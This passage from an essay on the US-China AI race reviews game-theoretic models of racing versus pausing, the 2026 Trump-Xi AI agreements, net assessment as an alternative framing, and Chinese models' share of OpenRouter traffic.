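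Abiri argues that clear rules can speed up investment by removing uncertainty about who is liable for harm. His main comparison is with environmental law. He credits environmental standards with creating Tesla and its Chinese rival BYD, and cites a 2017 review that found such rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. This may not carry over to AI. A rule that delayed every release by two months would cut a six-month lead in public models by a third. But if the company could keep using the new model in its own research during those two months, it would lose sales but very little of its technical lead. The effect of a safety rule on a country's lead therefore depends a lot on whether it restricts selling a model or building the next one.

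He attacks the third assumption most effectively. Without rules on labelling AI-generated content, screening orders for synthetic DNA or liability for harm, he expects machine-scale disinformation and hacking first, then easier access to biological weapons, and eventually AGI that nobody can control. These dangers would fall on the country that dropped its rules as well as on its rival, which is why he calls the result "mutually assured deregulation". An American law on model testing would not stop an attacker from downloading a Chinese model, but a rule on DNA orders would protect Americans whichever model the attacker used.

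### Does talk of a race create one?

A security dilemma arises when steps that one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe and prompt them to respond. The first state then sees the response as proof of the threat it feared, so a race can begin even if no state wants one.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) applies this to AI, starting from the payoffs that a supporter of racing would expect. A state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both do, and 0 if it holds back while its rival races. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both states race and get 2 when they could have had 3.

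Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower two of the payoffs. A mutual race is now worth 1, because haste raises the risk of catastrophes such as AI escaping control or preventive war. Racing alone is now worth 3, because the winner may not achieve the dominance it expects. That is equal to the payoff of mutual restraint, so a state that trusts its rival to hold back has no reason to race. But a state that values the prize slightly more is back in the original dilemma. Racing also still beats holding back when the rival is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open what a state should do in that case, and argue that the case is unrealistic because a state's own behaviour affects whether its rival races.

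In 2025 they saw little sign of a true race to AGI. Governments were investing little in frontier models, researchers still moved between countries, and companies were publishing their models' weights. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, from October 2026, likewise finds no secrecy on the scale of the nuclear arms race and no public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. It quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that US-associated actors have "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story of such a race. It adds that Washington has not consistently behaved as if it were racing, since it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls. The paper warns that China may start racing if it comes to believe that the United States already is.

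Some of this evidence has weakened. Chinese companies now seem to keep their best models to themselves, China has drafted export controls on advanced AI, and in November the United States restricted the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Both countries are becoming more secretive and more protective, as the security dilemma predicts. It is hard to tell how much race talk contributed, though, because Chinese leaders would have had reason to respond to American chip controls without it.

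### How the size of the prize changes the choice

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the value of winning as a number that can be varied. In the model, two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that pauses takes full precautions, and if it wins anyway, its AI is safe. A state that races moves faster, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that its AI escapes control and harms both states.

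A safe win is worth 1. Losing to a rival whose AI is safe is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. At *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing, and at *W* = 0 losing is as good as winning. A catastrophe does harm *C* to each state, measured against the value of a safe win.

Suppose the two states are equally capable. If they make the same choice, each wins half the time. If one races while the other pauses, the racer wins about 82% of the time, using the paper's lower setting for technological uncertainty. The racer's expected payoff is then

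0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × *C*) + 0.18 × (1 − *W*)

If it had paused as well, its expected payoff would have been 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − *W*). The table gives one state's expected payoff in each situation when a catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good (*C* = 1).

| What the two states do | Loser gets nothing (*W* = 1) | Loser keeps 30% (*W* = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.63 |
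| It pauses, the rival races | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Both race | 0.28 | 0.40 |

When the loser gets nothing, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if both paused than if both raced. When the loser keeps 30% of the prize, racing is better only against a rival that races. Two states that trust each other can then both pause, and neither gains by cheating. The technology is equally dangerous in both columns, which differ only in what the states believe the loser gets.

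For equal states, the formulas in the paper reduce to two simple conditions. Pausing is the best reply to a pausing rival when

C ≥ 2.59 × W − 1

and the best reply to a racing rival only when

C ≥ 9.86 × W − 1

With *C* at 1, a state should therefore race if *W* is above about 0.77, pause if *W* is below about 0.2, and do whatever it expects its rival to do if *W* is in between. An official who believes that "whoever wins AI wins" has set *W* to 1. Pausing when the rival also pauses then makes sense only if a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If the rival races, pausing makes sense only if a catastrophe is almost nine times as bad as winning is good.

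The word "pause" is misleading here because when both states pause in the model, one of them still builds superintelligence and collects the full prize safely. The choice is closer to careful development than to the moratorium Roussel and colleagues have in mind, which would also postpone the benefits. The model has only one round, so a state cannot pause first and race later if it catches the other cheating. The 15% risk comes from surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely.

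Roussel and colleagues think governments are coming to see loss of control as more harmful, which would make pausing easier. They cite open letters, polls, the safety declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and President Biden's executive order on AI that year. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Experts and the public may well be more worried than before, but the trend in Washington is less clear.

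### What Trump and Xi agreed

The United States and China did not agree to any limit on AI for the sake of safety at their summit in Washington from 24 to 26 September 2026. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and to set up a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry said they would also sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries. The White House announced that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but China's account still used the term "AI".

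An incident channel between the US and China could be useful. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, points out that neither government has a clear way to show that its AI agents got into the other's infrastructure by accident and not as an attack. But the agreement leaves open what counts as an incident and who would answer. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, writing in War on the Rocks' *Triumph or Procrastination?*, doubts that the channel will help much, because China finds it difficult to share information during a crisis.

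Fear of losing ground shaped the outcome on both sides. Trump wanted to protect the American lead, and he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He also ruled out sharing much technology, saying "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." China feared that a slowdown would make its second place permanent, and Bresnick thinks it suspects that American talk of safety is meant to do that.

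Beijing had some grounds for suspicion. Before the summit, Amodei proposed that companies "pace the frontier", and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the idea. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026) notes that Amodei combined this with tighter export controls and action against distillation, to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible". A country that was behind would be agreeing to stay behind if it accepted those terms. China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the proposal as fearmongering.

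Other motives mattered too. Bresnick thinks Beijing is optimistic about managing the near-term risks, so it may have seen little need to slow down anyway. The Brussels Times says China is gaining in models and expanding its electricity supply faster than the United States, so it had reason to expect better terms later. Export controls on chips were not on the agenda. The Business Times' *The Trump-Xi truce stops at AI; who gets caught in the middle?* argues that this is because the two governments can bargain over tariffs and rare earths but not AI capability, which both see as deciding their relative power.

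The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not take major military actions on its own, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In 2024 Biden and Xi made a narrower commitment to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Neither statement includes a way to check whether the two sides are complying. Nine days before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent outlined plans for the dialogue but did not say whether the incident channel was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the United States issued its rule on rented chips, which China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed.

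### What the race view gets right

Falling behind in AI can harm a country even if no country ever wins the race. If a hostile state could exploit security flaws in a country's power companies and hospitals several months before anyone fixed them, the damage would be real no matter who had the better model a year later. People who warn about losing often have this kind of harm in mind. But it is a reason to be well defended, and a country can improve its defences without being first.

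Urgency also raises money. The launch of Sputnik helped persuade Congress to create NASA and fund large-scale science education in 1958, which a calm report on Soviet engineering would probably not have done. But the money goes to whatever the public thinks the race is about, as when fear of a missile gap led the United States to build more missiles. In AI, frontier development already has plenty of money. Electronic records, worker training and independent testing get less attention because falling behind in them does not make headlines.

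The most interesting defence is that a comfortable lead makes a country safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a "healthy lead" would let the United States "cash in" part of it by spending extra time on making AI reliable during an intelligence explosion. He argued that the country could also negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add, on the racers' behalf, that safety researchers need advanced models to study and may soon need them as assistants.

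The model by Roussel and colleagues partly supports Aschenbrenner. In one scenario, a state has a lead large enough to win 88% of the time when both sides take the same care, the loser gets nothing, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good. The leader then does best to pause, whatever the follower does. The follower does best to race, because that raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The total risk of catastrophe is about 6%, compared with 15% if both raced. Two equal states in the same situation could bring the risk down to zero by both pausing, but if they did not trust each other they would both race, and the risk would be 15%. A lead therefore makes it less likely that both states race, but it also rules out both pausing.

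Aschenbrenner's argument also assumes that the leader would use its lead for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* doubts that the current American government would do so. It adds that China might attack before the United States got far enough ahead to dictate terms, and that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator inside the United States. There was a small test of Aschenbrenner's assumption in September, when Trump gave his belief that the country was at least a year ahead as a reason not to slow down.

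Racing may also undermine the safety research that a lead is supposed to allow time for. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. Many safety tests are also meant to show when a model has become too dangerous to develop further, which is of little use to a developer that cannot stop. A government that has told the public for years that stopping means losing will find it hard to stop, even if its lead is large enough to allow it.

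The evidence on negotiation is more favourable. Kyle Chan told reporters that Trump's confidence in an American lead "gives him more leeway" to approve talks with China, and Bessent said much the same in May. That confidence seems to have helped start talks, but it has not yet produced any restraint, and the country that is behind has an obvious reason to wait for better terms.

### Better ways to compare two rivals

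Net assessment is the most established alternative to asking who is winning. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which Andrew Marshall ran from 1973 to 2015, compared the United States and the Soviet Union over decades. It studied how each would respond to the other and where one side's strengths met the other's weaknesses. In a standard example, analysts compared the two sides' bombers but also considered the huge sums the Soviet Union spent on air defences against American bombers, money it could not spend on weapons to attack the United States.

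Applied to AI, this approach would mean estimating how much a step hurts the rival and what the rival will do next. Allowing more chip sales, for instance, may slow Huawei but speed up Moonshot, and restricting them may do the reverse, so an assessor would have to estimate both effects together. Net assessment needs people who know both countries, a capacity that Vivek Chilukuri found Washington lacked. It is also slow, which is a serious drawback when a single model release can change the comparison.

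Colin Kahl, the former Pentagon official who estimated each country's share of the world's compute, has suggested two simpler corrections. With Jim Mitre of RAND, he divides the contest into five races, so that a lead in frontier models is not mistaken for a lead in all of them. He also describes the likely result as "asymmetric bipolarity", meaning two leading AI powers with different strengths. That fits the evidence of late 2026 quite well: the United States is ahead in frontier models and compute, China is ahead in industrial robots and cheap open-weight models, and neither has a clear lead in adoption or military use.

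Adding up the wins across five rankings can still mislead, because the races affect one another. Compute helps in nearly all of them, whereas a lead in factory robots has so far done little for anyone's language models. Bipolarity could also be temporary, because if AI takes over most AI research, a modest American lead in models might spread to everything else.

To address that possibility, RAND's work on decisive economic advantage recommends that governments watch for gaps that reinforce themselves. Warning signs would include a lag that grows for several model generations in a row, a research speed-up in only one country, and a follower that can no longer get the hardware it needs to respond. In Sytsma's model, a shrinking 18-month lead is less alarming than a six-month lead that reinforces itself.

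### Who is winning on OpenRouter?

According to The Brussels Times, American models handled about 70% of the tokens that passed through OpenRouter in the autumn of 2025 and about 30% a year later, as developers moved to DeepSeek, Qwen and other Chinese models. By Sriram Krishnan's test, market share, the United States was losing badly. It is more useful to ask what China is ahead in, for how long, what it can use the lead for, and what could reverse it.

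China leads in the amount of text its models process for OpenRouter's price-conscious developers. DeepSeek charges $0.14 per million input tokens for V4 Flash, while OpenAI charges $5 for GPT-5.5, about 36 times as much. The token count is not evidence of which models are most capable.

The lead may not last. Developers can switch models easily, so a share that fell by 40 points in a year can rise again. The lead would look more durable if Chinese models kept their share after American companies cut their prices.

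Chinese models' lead in use is worth little money at the moment. Suppose that, of every 100 million input tokens, 70 million went to models at DeepSeek's price and 30 million to models at OpenAI's. The Chinese companies would earn $9.80 and the American ones $150. The real gap is smaller because American companies sell cheap models too, but they probably still earn more. Heavy use also doesn't automatically improve Chinese models, as it would have to for the lead to reinforce itself. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so much of the data from that use may stay with whoever hosts it. The lead could matter more as a source of influence, if programmers around the world learn to program with Qwen and build their tools around it.

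American companies could reverse this shift by releasing good open-weight models or charging less, and Beijing could undermine it by enforcing the export controls it drafted in October. Developers' habits and tools would be harder to change than prices, so the number of programs they build on each country's models deserves more attention than the weekly token count. Weaker safety rules would do little to bring back the developers who left, because they were mostly looking for cheaper models, but an official who saw only the fall from 70% to 30% might conclude that American companies needed fewer safety rules to catch up.
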